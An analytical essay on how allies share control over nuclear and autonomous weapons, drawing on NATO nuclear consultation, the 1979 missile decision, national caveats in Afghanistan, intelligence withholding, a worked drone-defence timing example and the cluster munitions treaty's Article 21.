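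The American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Secretary General Manlio Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. American officials also argued that an enemy might prevent a decision by destroying a single channel of communication. Privately, and perhaps without the allies realising it, they saw no obligation to consult NATO even about a formal request from its supreme commander until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it.

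By keeping the rules vague, the allies also avoided an argument they might not have been able to settle. A rule requiring unanimity would have made the nuclear threat less believable, and a rule plainly letting the United States ignore the countries hosting its weapons would have been hard to defend in their parliaments. Michaels concludes that NATO's leaders protected political cohesion in peacetime at the risk of chaos in war. This is persuasive, but the war never came, so nobody can know how the United States would have treated a West German objection.

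The exercises offer some evidence about whether consultation could have worked. In the 1975 exercise, NATO's commanders had to send a warning before each request so that ministers would have time to think. The allies discussed these messages, and the Secretary General passed their views to the nuclear powers. The procedure worked in theory, but American officials worried about how long the messages took. Senior politicians rarely took part in the exercises, and none took part in Able Archer in 1983. One participant in a 1968 exercise noticed that staff officers were being taught to make the situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve the request.

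Consultation could probably have worked during a conventional war lasting several days, especially for a first, limited nuclear strike, because the West German chancellor would have had time to call the American president. It could not have worked in the minutes after a missile launch, as the allies had accepted in Athens. Consulting could also have been dangerous, because the allies' efforts to restrain one another might have looked to Moscow like the start of an attack. In early 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its foreign stations to look for preparations for a NATO nuclear attack, and its instructions described NATO's consultations in detail.

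American presidents dealt with the lack of time by giving orders in advance. A 1959 memo allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons when the urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The National Security Archive says these instructions allowed almost automatic use against incoming bombers but restrained impulsive use elsewhere.

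In 1965 Canada gained a say over the use of nuclear weapons in North American air defence, where American and Canadian fighters, some armed with nuclear missiles, served under a joint command. President Johnson and Prime Minister Lester Pearson agreed that their governments would consult before declaring the highest alert or an air defence emergency. After that declaration, the joint commander could use the weapons without seeking approval for each bomber. Canada's say was still incomplete, because an exception for "emergency circumstances" let the commander act even without the declaration. But Pearson had approved these terms beforehand, which gave Canada more influence than a phone call during an attack would have.

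### The missile decision of 1979

The strongest evidence that hesitant allies can produce restraint is NATO's decision about intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers, without France, agreed on a response, set out in *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979).

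NATO would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe, each with one warhead: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace an older Pershing, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. At the same time, the United States would offer to negotiate equal, verifiable limits on American and Soviet missiles of this kind. The ministers promised to review how many missiles NATO needed in light of "concrete results" from the talks. A special group of allied officials would follow the negotiations.

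NATO ministers also decided to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe as soon as feasible. The 572 new warheads had to fit within the smaller total, so NATO would have to remove older ones to make room.

Belgium and the Netherlands endorsed the plan but put off deciding whether to accept the 48 cruise missiles assigned to each. The Danish parliament later passed resolutions against paying for the missile bases, but these did not change the plan.

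In October 1983, a few weeks before the first new missiles arrived, the Nuclear Planning Group met at Montebello in Canada and agreed to withdraw another 1,400 warheads over five to six years. NATO's *The Montebello Decision on reductions of Nuclear Forces* (1983) puts the total reduction since 1979 at 2,400. NATO would also remove one older warhead for each new missile it deployed, so deploying all 572 would have raised the total to 2,972. Britain's defence ministry told parliament in November 1987 that NATO had reached its target of 4,600 warheads in Europe (Hansard, 1987).

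The following month, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty lasted until 2019.

### What the hesitant allies caused

The hesitant governments were mainly responsible for linking the missiles to an arms-control offer. Several European governments doubted that their parties and parliaments would accept the missiles alone, and the ministers recorded that they had noted "the positions of certain members". The link remained after the governments that made it had left office. At Montebello, ministers still promised to halt or reverse the deployment, and even dismantle missiles already in place, if the talks produced a balanced agreement.

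Military planners had more to do with the warhead cuts. NATO had been studying how many nuclear weapons it needed since 1977, two years before the missile decision. A group of senior officials and experts called the High Level Group did much of this work for the Nuclear Planning Group. Many of the older weapons had short ranges and would have exploded on allied territory, so planners had their own reasons to give them up, though they wanted better weapons in return. Ministers at Montebello approved possible improvements to the remaining systems along with the cuts, as a British minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

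Public opposition probably explains why ministers announced the cuts when they did. The Montebello text denied "the impression that NATO has been fuelling an arms build-up", which suggests its drafters had the protests in mind. NATO did not bargain for anything in return, and a British minister told parliament that the alliance had not agreed the cut with the Warsaw Pact (Hansard, 1987).

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles on both sides in 1981, but Soviet leaders refused for years, partly because the plan left out British and French nuclear forces. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted a version of it. Hesitant NATO allies had helped make the American offer politically necessary, but they did not persuade Gorbachev, and the proposal might have led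 nowhere if NATO had not deployed missiles it could trade away.

Supporters of the deployment therefore argued that hesitation helped the Soviet Union, because Moscow had reason to wait instead of making concessions if it thought a European parliament might cancel the missiles. Moscow did try to influence the decision. In late 1979 it began withdrawing 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany while urging NATO to forgo the missiles, as Papers Past's *Gromyko expected to continue pressure on N.A.T.O. plan* reported shortly before the vote. At Montebello, allied ministers accused Moscow of a "long-term aim of dividing the Alliance".

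The argument applies better to West Germany than to the smaller allies. West Germany was to take all 108 Pershings, and a refusal there could have ended the programme. The Soviet Union left the talks in November 1983, right after the West German parliament approved the missiles, which suggests it had been hoping for a different vote. Belgium and the Netherlands were to take only 96 of the 572 missiles. The Soviet Union held out for another four years after Britain, Italy and West Germany had begun deploying, so the Dutch and Belgian delays can hardly have been its main reason for doing so.

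The Netherlands also tested whether Moscow would limit its missiles. In June 1984 the Dutch government announced that it would accept its 48 missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. The Soviet Union could have kept the missiles out of the Netherlands by freezing its own, but it had 441 by the deadline. The Dutch government then agreed to take the missiles in 1988. The INF Treaty cancelled the deployment before they arrived. Belgium received its first missiles in March 1985. NATO could cover both delays because the other countries had deployed on schedule.

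### Shared control of an autonomous weapon

Nuclear sharing was possible because one country held nearly all the warheads. Britain and France had their own, but the warheads meant for other allies' forces belonged to the United States. American guards could count them and lock them up, and an ally without a warhead had no nuclear weapon. The United States could also decide what to share, and with whom, without needing other owners to agree.

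Many allies can make autonomous weapons, and software is easy to copy, so no single government could hold them all. Shared control is more practical for weapons that one ally owns and another hosts, or that several allies buy together.

#### A joint release setting

The interceptor battery can fire either when an officer approves each shot or after eight seconds unless an officer stops it. If the United States stationed one in Belgium, the two governments could lock the second mode with a code, giving half to an American officer and half to a Belgian officer. The battery could fire without approval only if both officers entered their halves, but either officer could switch it back to requiring approval for each shot.

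This arrangement would give Belgium a veto over the battery's autonomous mode, while the Americans could still use the battery with human approval. Belgium would not judge individual targets, since an interceptor has only a few seconds, too little time to consult two governments about each shot. The arrangement would resemble Canada's 1965 agreement with the United States, in which the two governments decided when defensive weapons could fire freely and left individual shots to a commander. Belgium and the United States could agree on an alert level or a number of incoming drones that would justify unlocking the mode, and make the permission expire after twelve hours.

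Laird's objection to detailed procedures would come up again, because an attacker might cut the link to Brussels, or a Belgian officer might switch the battery to approval in the middle of a mass attack. Wiesner's observation about where to keep the code suggests a partial answer, which is to put both officers at the battery so that they don't need a link to their capitals. The Belgian government would then have to trust its officer's judgement and instructions, giving up some control for speed.

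If the American owner wrote the battery's software, it could also change a software lock. The Thor missiles did not have this weakness, because British crews physically operated them and no update could remove their part in the launch. Belgium would be safer with a physical switch in the firing circuit, guarded by its own soldiers, and the right to approve updates.

Oktenli's strictest-threshold rule for shared systems would extend this kind of control across a whole network. Every participant could restrain the use of the shared systems, which the United States refused to allow with nuclear weapons. A joint lock on a single battery would be easier to negotiate because it involves only two governments and does not affect the rest of the network.

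#### A planning group

A planning group on autonomous weapons would be less intrusive than a lock. Ministers could compare test results, study accidents, and agree in advance which uses are acceptable in which situations, as the Nuclear Planning Group did when it wrote guidelines for first use. Officials and engineers could do the detailed work, as the High Level Group does for nuclear weapons. NATO's AI review board could contribute, but it is not responsible for planning how weapons are used.

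NATO's consultation on nuclear weapons has lasted. Its High Level Group met in Helsinki on 21 October 2026 to discuss modernising the alliance's nuclear capabilities and strengthening its planning, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting* (2026).

In the Nuclear Planning Group in 1967, the United States and Britain had the weapons and the other members wanted information. In a similar group on autonomous weapons, most members would have some of their own and would have to reveal how they use them. That might make the exchange fairer, or each government might wait for the others to disclose their tests. A few states could begin with weapons they already operate together, as the Nuclear Planning Group began with seats for only seven members.

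The group could also adapt the rule on special weight. The 1968 version did not cover states that only supplied information, so if a Belgian radar guided an American interceptor launched from Dutch territory, Belgium would have no special claim. A new rule would need to include the country whose data made the shot possible.

#### A host veto and a conditional deployment

Britain's leverage over cruise missile convoys would be hard to reproduce with small drones. A cruise missile launcher needed roads, escorts and a firing area, whereas soldiers can launch a small drone from a crate. A host country could object most effectively before the weapon arrived, or by refusing it the radio frequencies and airspace it needed.

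Allies could instead accept a new weapon on conditions, as NATO did in 1979. For example, NATO could buy autonomous interceptors, retire older systems that have no log or off switch, and offer Russia limits on autonomous attack drones. It could retire those systems on its own, as it could cut warheads then. The offer to Russia would probably fail, because Moscow and Washington both oppose a binding treaty and inspectors cannot verify software limits by counting launchers.

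A condition like the Dutch one of 1984 would be more useful between allies. A government could agree to host an ally's autonomous interceptors from a fixed date if joint tests by then showed fewer than an agreed number of attacks on simulated civilian aircraft. The owner would know what it had to achieve, and the host could not keep inventing reasons for delay. They would have to agree on the test conditions first, because a battery that performs well against ten drones in clear weather may make many more mistakes against two hundred in fog.

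## National limits inside a joint operation

Allies rarely got a veto over another country's nuclear weapons, but a government can hold back its own soldiers without anyone's permission. When it sends them on a joint operation, it can decide where they may go and when they may fire. These limits, called national caveats, have let reluctant governments join operations they might otherwise have avoided, though the allies beside them have sometimes suffered as a result.

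### Caveats and the red card

Each contingent in a NATO operation names an officer to hold its "red card". If the multinational commander plans a mission that the officer's government does not allow, the officer tells the commander that the contingent cannot or will not take part. Saideman and Auerswald explain in *Comparing Caveats* that these officers work from instructions sent from home. Some instructions are simple, such as staying out of a certain area or not firing unless fired upon. Others leave the choice to the officer, who often has to phone the capital and wait for an answer.

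Governments normally tell NATO and the other contingents about their written caveats, so a commander can plan around them. They are less open about unwritten ones, which others may discover only when they ask for help. Units in the field also restrain themselves to avoid political controversy at home. More than one senior commander told Saideman and Auerswald that unstated caveats were "insidious".

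### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya

NATO's force in Kosovo may have encountered unstated caveats in early 2008, when violence broke out in Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence. *Fighting against allies*, a 2014 Massey University thesis, attributes security crises in Kosovo, Bosnia and Rwanda to caveats. Public counts of caveats are rare because many governments classify their rules of engagement, and the best-known counts are for Afghanistan.

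NATO's force in Afghanistan had about 32,000 troops from 37 countries in late 2006, according to OODA Loop's *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan*. Senior NATO officers put the number of known restrictions on these troops at between 50 and 80, but nobody knows how many unwritten ones there were.

In the spring of 2006, rioters in the northern Afghan city of Meymana attacked a Norwegian team, which was outgunned and called for help. *NATO at War* (2014) reports that NATO's headquarters could not send nearby troops, most importantly Germans, because of their national caveats. German officials later said that NATO had never asked German troops to help an ally and that their defence minister could have approved such a request. Allied officials disputed this.

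Other caveats delayed troops or confined them to one region. After a mass prison break in the summer of 2008, a French team and the Afghan battalion it was mentoring arrived about 24 hours late because the team needed permission from Paris. Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation. German mentors could not leave the north, so the Afghan battalions they trained went to fight elsewhere without them.

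One German caveat worked much like a threshold for an autonomous weapon. It barred lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent", so German soldiers could not fire on fighters who were retreating or moving to a new position. This lowered the chance that a German patrol would shoot the wrong person, but ministers could change the rule. In April 2009, as fighting spread north, the defence minister lifted some of the restrictions, and members of parliament's defence committee were surprised to learn of it in July. Saideman and Auerswald think the German army probably became more cautious again in practice after a controversial airstrike that September.

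They also argue that caveats and low troop numbers together eased pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. The effect of the caveats is hard to separate from that of the troop shortage. Without caveats, some contingents might never have gone to Afghanistan, which would have made the shortage worse.

The same pattern appeared outside Afghanistan. In *NATO in Afghanistan*, which draws on more than 250 interviews, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) also examine the 2011 air campaign over Libya. They conclude that domestic politics shaped what each ally's forces could do there too.

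### Why some governments impose more limits

Saideman and Auerswald trace caveats to who decides on military force at home. In a coalition government, several parties have to agree before troops can go, and the least enthusiastic party can demand conditions. The parties must agree again to lift a condition later. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can impose as many or as few caveats as he or she likes, so the result depends on the person. Leaders who care most about how their soldiers behave tend to restrict them, while leaders who care most about the outcome tend to leave them freer.

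Canada loosened the limits on its troops in Afghanistan when a new general took charge of its armed forces. General Ray Henault, who led them until 2005, had drawn lessons from Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a detainee to death. Under Henault, commanders in Afghanistan had to ask Ottawa before risky missions, and an answer could take 24 hours or more. General Rick Hillier, a Canadian who commanded the whole NATO force in 2004, had to ask a Canadian colonel for Canadian troops, and the colonel often refused. Hillier called the troops "CAN'T BATs", a pun on NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. After succeeding Henault, Hillier let commanders act first and explain afterwards.

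The table shows how Saideman and Auerswald rated the 16 countries with at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009.

| Government | Tight caveats | Medium | Medium, later loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for at least part of the time | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | | Denmark |
| Presidential, or led by one party | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

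Two countries may be in the wrong rows. The study covers 2003 to 2009, but Turkey's last coalition government ended in 2002, while Australia had one until 2007. If they swap rows, each row has three countries with tight caveats. The rows still differ in how many countries had loose caveats. Five of the eight countries with a single dominant leader did, but Denmark was the only coalition that did. This fits the theory quite well, since a single leader can choose tight or loose caveats, while a coalition seldom gives its soldiers much freedom.

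Other explanations fit the cases less well. Spain kept tight caveats even though it had suffered a major terrorist attack. Polish troops had few restrictions, although only 21 per cent of Poles supported the war. National military culture changes too slowly to explain Canada's turnaround.

Several of the allies most cautious about autonomous weapons, including Belgium and Germany, have coalition governments. If the pattern holds, their risk thresholds will change slowly even when ministers want to change them. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a new leader could loosen or tighten the threshold within months.

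### Fighter aircraft over the eastern border

In September 2025 nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Tidey reports in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* that most allied defence ministers called the next month for fewer national caveats in northern and eastern Europe. One government might let its pilots shoot at an object based on a radar reading, while another might require them to see it first. Governments also differed over what weapons their fighters could carry.

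The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted one set of rules for everyone. Sweden's minister recommended the Swedish practice of letting the pilot or ship's commander decide. The American ambassador to NATO said caveats on fighters made it harder for the alliance's supreme commander to respond immediately. Secretary General Mark Rutte said the caveats were "holding us back".

The drones over Poland were weak evidence for this, because NATO officials said caveats had caused no problem that night. The ministers were worried about a larger or faster attack. NATO's leaders had tried to cut caveats before, at their 2006 Riga summit, with little result. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that air defence gave the allies a better chance this time. He still called the idea that caveats might soon disappear "far-fetched", because governments regard killing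 and dying as their highest sovereign decision.

In summer 2026, NATO decided to turn its air policing mission in the Baltic states into an air defence mission, Perminas reported from Lithuania in *Kaunas*. Allies met on 12 August over new violations in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026). A month later, Altman (2026) reported in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that the alliance was adapting its air defence plans. Any remaining caveat on firing matters more on an air defence mission, because pilots may have to shoot, whereas on a policing mission they mostly identify and escort intruders.

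### Withholding data

A government can also limit how an ally uses its intelligence by withholding it. Britain, which has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, had for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard stopped the boats and arrested the crews. In September 2025 the American military began destroying the boats instead. Bertrand (2025) reported in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain soon stopped sharing intelligence about such boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

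Bertrand relied on unnamed sources. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report "false" without giving a reason, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that Downing Street did not deny the report.

Canada chose a narrower limit. It kept working with the Coast Guard but told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes. Colombia announced that it was suspending all intelligence sharing with the United States. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence agencies said that they too had become more selective about what they shared, even on Russia, according to a letter to the US director of national intelligence from Democratic Representatives Himes and Castro (2025).

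Intelligence officers do not regard such limits as a break between allies. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares the exchange of intelligence to a network of pipes and valves. Every report carries markings that show who may see it, and the service that produced it can restrict its reuse. By that account, Britain restricted one channel of intelligence sharing with Washington and left the rest of the relationship alone.

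The strikes continued after Britain reduced its part in them. The United States had acknowledged 19 strikes and 76 deaths when the British decision became public, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. The death toll had reached 83 by the time of Just Security's legal analysis later that month. Britain's involvement did not end entirely, as British personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to defence ministry records cited in Overton (2026), *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*.

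Withholding information hurts far more when the ally has no substitute. In 2025 the United States paused its intelligence support to Ukraine, which Carleton University judged more damaging than the loss of weapons deliveries. A small ally can therefore use data to influence a stronger one only if its sensors detect something that nobody else's do.

AI makes this kind of limit harder to apply. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments often protect their secrets by sharing only finished reports. AI systems need raw data, and much more of it, for both training and operation. A government that shares a report about one boat knows roughly what the recipient can do with it, but a continuous radar feed contributes to every shot the network takes. The government supplying that feed learns of a shot it would have refused to support only after the missile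 has landed.

### When nobody has time to object

A red card works because the commander must first propose the mission to a national officer, who checks it against the country's instructions, perhaps confirming them with the capital overnight. If the officer refuses, the commander looks for another unit. When software connects one ally's radar to another's launcher, the radar's owner may never be asked. The owner's soldiers are not firing, so a caveat on their use of force does not obviously apply.

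Lin-Greenberg expected AI to strain alliances because allies with different interests need time to negotiate, and AI leaves them less of it. An ally's system can find a target that will soon move, and an adversary's systems can attack faster. Members also trust the technology to different degrees, so some may want to check a machine's findings while others would act on them at once.

Lin-Greenberg proposes giving commanders authority in advance, as NATO did in the late 1970s. NATO analysts had thought that the Soviet bloc needed 30 days to prepare an invasion, which left the allies a week to decide on a response. New Soviet-bloc forces cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to four. NATO then let senior commanders order certain defensive measures without waiting for governments. It later considered similar authority for shooting down ballistic missiles, which would arrive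 before any political discussion could begin. Lin-Greenberg concedes that a junior commander with such authority might use force in ways that governments did not want, and that an enemy could exploit this with false information.

Advance authority solves the problem only if all the governments delegate the same powers. If one has authorised firing without approval and another has not, the commander still does not know which instruction to follow. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists a research question for American officers on how networks that rapidly recombine different countries' sensors and weapons could account for those countries' different rules.

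Oktenli doubts that the chain of command can handle differing national limits. NATO's targeting procedure moves through phases in which a commander decides, and a faster, more autonomous chain is meant to avoid waiting for those decisions. Under Oktenli's strictest-threshold rule, governments would instead declare their limits to the software beforehand and rehearse disagreements, and the system would log which limit it applied.

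A machine-readable declaration would be stricter than a caveat because a government could no longer leave its limits unwritten. The software would ignore any limit the government had not declared. This would remove the surprises that commanders complained of in Afghanistan, but governments that like to keep their options open would resist it.

Allies are already building the networks that would need such rules. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli describes a February 2026 naval exercise in which Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous systems. In earlier exercises in the series, the three navies controlled one another's autonomous craft.

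### Ten drones in thirty seconds

Suppose three allies defend a base together. Ally A supplies the radar and requires one of its operators to approve each target, which takes 20 seconds. Ally B owns the launcher and lets it fire by itself at hostile drones inside an approved zone, which takes two seconds. Ally C commands the defence, and under its own rule an officer has eight seconds to stop a shot before the launcher fires. Once the radar detects a drone, the launcher has 30 seconds to fire.

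Every rule works against a single drone. Under B's rule, an interceptor launches after two seconds, and under C's, after ten. A's rule takes 22 seconds, including the launch, which leaves eight to spare. It also gives someone the best chance to notice if the supposed drone is a rescue helicopter.

Now ten drones arrive at once, and A has two operators on duty. Assume that B has enough interceptors and that none misses.

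| Rule | One drone | Ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| The shooter's (B) | Fires after 2 seconds | Stops all ten |
| The commander's (C) | Fires after 10 seconds | Stops all ten |
| The strictest (A) | Fires after 22 seconds | Stops two, lets eight through |
| A approves the whole raid once | Fires after 22 seconds | Stops all ten |

Under the strictest rule, each of A's two operators finishes one approval after 20 seconds and would finish a second after 40 seconds, which is too late. They could handle all ten drones only if each approval took less than six seconds or the radar gave them 102 seconds of warning.

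The extra 72 seconds would not always be hard to gain. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in that time, so placing a radar a little further forward might be enough. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour covers 18 kilometres, and it may fly too low for a distant radar to see. A strict rule therefore weakens the defence much less against slow drones than against missiles, provided the allies pay for better sensors.

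C's rule gives the officer little control during a raid, though it looks like a compromise. The officer has eight seconds to check ten tracks, and the launcher fires at every track the officer has not had time to check.

A can keep human approval and still stop all ten drones if it approves them as a group. Its operators look at the ten tracks together, remove any that seem doubtful and approve the rest with one command after 20 seconds. If they divide the tracks between them, each operator has about four seconds per track instead of the original 20, and A's government would have to decide whether that still counts as a human decision on each target. A could make the change more acceptable by limiting the approval to the tracks on the screen and having it expire within seconds, so that the launcher could not fire at an eleventh object.

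### Objections to the strictest rule

The most serious objection to Oktenli's proposal is that B's soldiers at the base might die because of a rule their own government never adopted. Raid approval solves this problem in the example, but it would fail if the drones came from several directions a few seconds apart, since each new group would need another 20 seconds. Allies could find out how often that happens only by testing their operators, so they have a good reason to rehearse disagreements before a war.

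Another answer is to require less consent for defence. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a more detailed version of the strictest-rule idea, in which the allies' computers calculate the most permissive use of force that every participant accepts. The consent needed would then depend on the type of force. One country's digital signature could be enough to shoot down a confirmed incoming threat. An attack on a type of target the allies had vetted beforehand might need a majority, and any other attack might need all of them.

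In the example, the exception for defence would let B fire after two seconds. But it would cancel A's threshold in the situation A wrote it for, unless A had already agreed to the exception. In effect, A would have to adopt a looser rule for interceptors than for other weapons. Many cautious governments might accept that, because interceptors shoot at machines and mostly protect the allies' own people, though they would still have to consider the helicopter.

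Geopolitical Monitor's version also restricts what weapons may do when the allies lose contact with one another, and lifts the restriction only after fresh approval. This is sensible for a weapon that searches for targets but dangerous for a base under attack. An enemy could jam the link and then send drones, knowing that the launcher had just switched to its slowest rule. The allies would need a different default for air defence, and A would have to accept that its operators might have no say when the link failed.

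B and C might respond to the strictest rule by leaving A out. Suppose B has a weaker radar that gives only 12 seconds of warning. That is useless under A's rule, but under C's rule the launcher could still stop all ten drones. B and C would then do better without A, and A would lose both its place in the network and its influence over the base's defence. If B had no radar, they would need A, since stopping two drones is better than stopping none. Raid approval removes most of the reason to exclude A.

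Experience in Afghanistan suggests that allies work around cautious partners. Hillier frequently used other countries' troops when the Canadians could not act, and Saideman and Auerswald found that Canada later gained more influence than Germany because its troops were more flexible. A government that insists on the strictest rule can expect its allies to work around it too, unless it contributes something they cannot easily replace.

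It may also be unclear which rule is the strictest. Suppose that B did not require human approval but did require a 15-second camera check to confirm what the radar had found. B would fire after 17 seconds under its own rule, and the launcher would fire after 22 under A's. If the system had to meet both requirements one after the other, it would take 37 seconds and could not stop even one drone. Software that applied several countries' limits would have to run the checks at the same time, and the allies would have to look for such combinations before connecting their systems.

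Knowing the allies' thresholds would also help an adversary. Oktenli warns in Global Security Review that visible differences between allies give an enemy "a map of where the alliance hesitates", but also suggests that allies publish their rules. Allies could instead exchange the details in secret, although an enemy could still learn much by sending drones and timing the response. Oktenli also proposes a common procedure to halt any ally's system, which carries less of this risk and could be adopted without agreeing on a threshold.

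The strictest rule would make A's legal position clearer, but not necessarily more comfortable. If B's launcher fires under B's rule, A has supplied a radar track and may or may not be liable for assisting B. If A's operator approves the shot, A has taken part in the decision and must answer for it. If the software mistakes a helicopter for a drone and the operator approves the shot, A can hardly blame B. B may also question A about the eight drones that got through, even though A's lawyers would say it broke no law.

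The log would help establish what happened. In Geopolitical Monitor's version, each country keeps its own records secret and gives its allies only a short code computed from them. If anyone later altered a record, it would no longer match the code, so an agreed body could check the sequence of decisions without reading classified files. A match would show that the record had not changed since the code was computed, but not that it was accurate or complete when B's system wrote it. A should therefore insist on the right to see the records themselves after an accident, and would have to obtain it before connecting its radar.

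## Treaty and funding clauses that let allies with different laws work together

A government can relax a national caveat quickly, but a treaty binds it until it formally leaves. More than twenty NATO members have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter small explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives don't go off at first and kill civilians years later. The United States has not joined the treaty, so officers from countries that have need to know what they may do in an operation where American forces might use these weapons.

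Article 1 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) forbids the parties to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. On a strict reading, a Dutch officer who helped plan an air campaign could break the law if an American pilot then dropped a cluster bomb. Article 19 rules out reservations, so any exception to protect such officers had to be in the treaty itself.

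Several governments raised the problem during the negotiations, according to The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011). Negotiators responded by adding Article 21 at the final stage. Human Rights Watch counts six other weapons treaties that forbid assistance, and none has such a clause.

### Article 21, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 obliges the parties to encourage all other states to join. Paragraph 2 requires them to tell non-party governments what the treaty obliges parties to do, to promote the treaty's norms, and to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-parties from using cluster munitions.

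Despite Article 1, paragraph 3 allows the parties and their soldiers, in accordance with international law, to join in military cooperation and operations with non-parties "that might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". A Dutch officer may therefore work in an American headquarters.

Under paragraph 4, the exception does not allow a party to develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, to stockpile, transfer or use them itself, or to expressly request their use where "the choice of munitions used is within its exclusive control".

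Paragraph 4 forbids a country to request cluster bombs only when it alone controls the choice of weapon. If a Dutch company under fire calls for an American air strike and the Dutch officer alone decides which bomb the aircraft drops, the officer may not ask for a cluster bomb. If the pilot or an American headquarters has a say, paragraph 4 does not forbid the request.

Paragraph 4 does not mention assistance, and governments and campaigners have argued about that omission ever since. Human Rights Watch (2010) maintains that a party may join an operation only if its role does not amount to assistance, because the treaty aims to end the suffering these weapons cause "for all time". Paragraph 2 supports this view, since refuelling a bomber for a strike would conflict with the duty to discourage that strike. Supporters of a broader reading can point to the word "notwithstanding" in paragraph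 3. If that paragraph allowed only what Article 1 already permitted, it would have no legal effect, although it might still reassure soldiers.

The table applies both readings to a party fighting beside a non-party. The entries are inferences from the treaty's wording.

| What the party does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fights in the same operation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asks for an air strike and leaves the weapon to the ally | Allowed, unless it expects cluster bombs | Allowed |
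| Refuels an aircraft that it knows is carrying cluster bombs | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Lets the ally store cluster munitions on its soil | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Fires the ally's cluster munitions with its own troops | Forbidden | Forbidden |

National laws have not settled the dispute. Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross examined one law that protects soldiers from prosecution for merely taking part in joint activities with a country outside the cluster munitions treaty. They thought that helping more directly to use the weapons would still be a crime. Canada's 2014 law is more permissive and lets a Canadian officer direct an activity that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions.

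Article 21 has served its military purpose. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* reports that a speaker in a June 2025 British parliamentary debate said British forces had operated effectively with all their allies, including in combat, since the treaty took effect in 2010.

### American shells from German soil

In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine. The United States, Ukraine and Russia do not belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Germany does. German reporters later traced some of the shells to an American army depot in Germany.

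Germany could argue that it had not broken the treaty. Article 3 requires a party to destroy stocks under its "jurisdiction and control", and the American army controlled the depot. The treaty defines a transfer as a change of title and control as well as physical movement across a border, and the United States gave the shells to Ukraine. Paragraph 4 bars a party only from transferring the weapons itself. On the narrow reading, however, Germany assisted the transfer by letting the shells stay in the country and then leave it. Human Rights Watch (2011) had already listed four disputed questions about assistance: transit, foreign stockpiles, joint operations and investment in manufacturers.

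The duty to discourage the use of cluster munitions had little effect, and Ukraine received the shells. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said publicly that Britain's treaty obligations included discouraging their use. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention for Germany as foreign minister, defended the ban but said that Germany could not block the United States in the circumstances. Some supporters of the transfer stressed that Ukraine would use the shells in self-defence, but Finabel (2023), an organisation of European armies, pointed out that the law of war imposes the same obligations on attacker and defender.

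### The landmine ban and the states that left it

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines also forbids reservations and helping others do what it bans, but it has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. Several parties therefore wrote their own exceptions. Britain, Canada and Australia declared that merely taking part in an operation with forces that use mines would not count as assistance. Other governments said their troops would not plan the use of mines, agree to rules of engagement that allowed it, or take direct military advantage of mines an ally had laid.

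Allies that stored American mines also disagreed about whether the mines could stay. Norway had them removed from the equipment it stored for the Marines. Germany let them remain, arguing that they were not under its jurisdiction or control. Human Rights Watch cites the landmine treaty as a precedent for a broad ban on assistance, but the precedent is largely untested in battle. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, so its allies have rarely had to decide how to operate alongside American forces using them.

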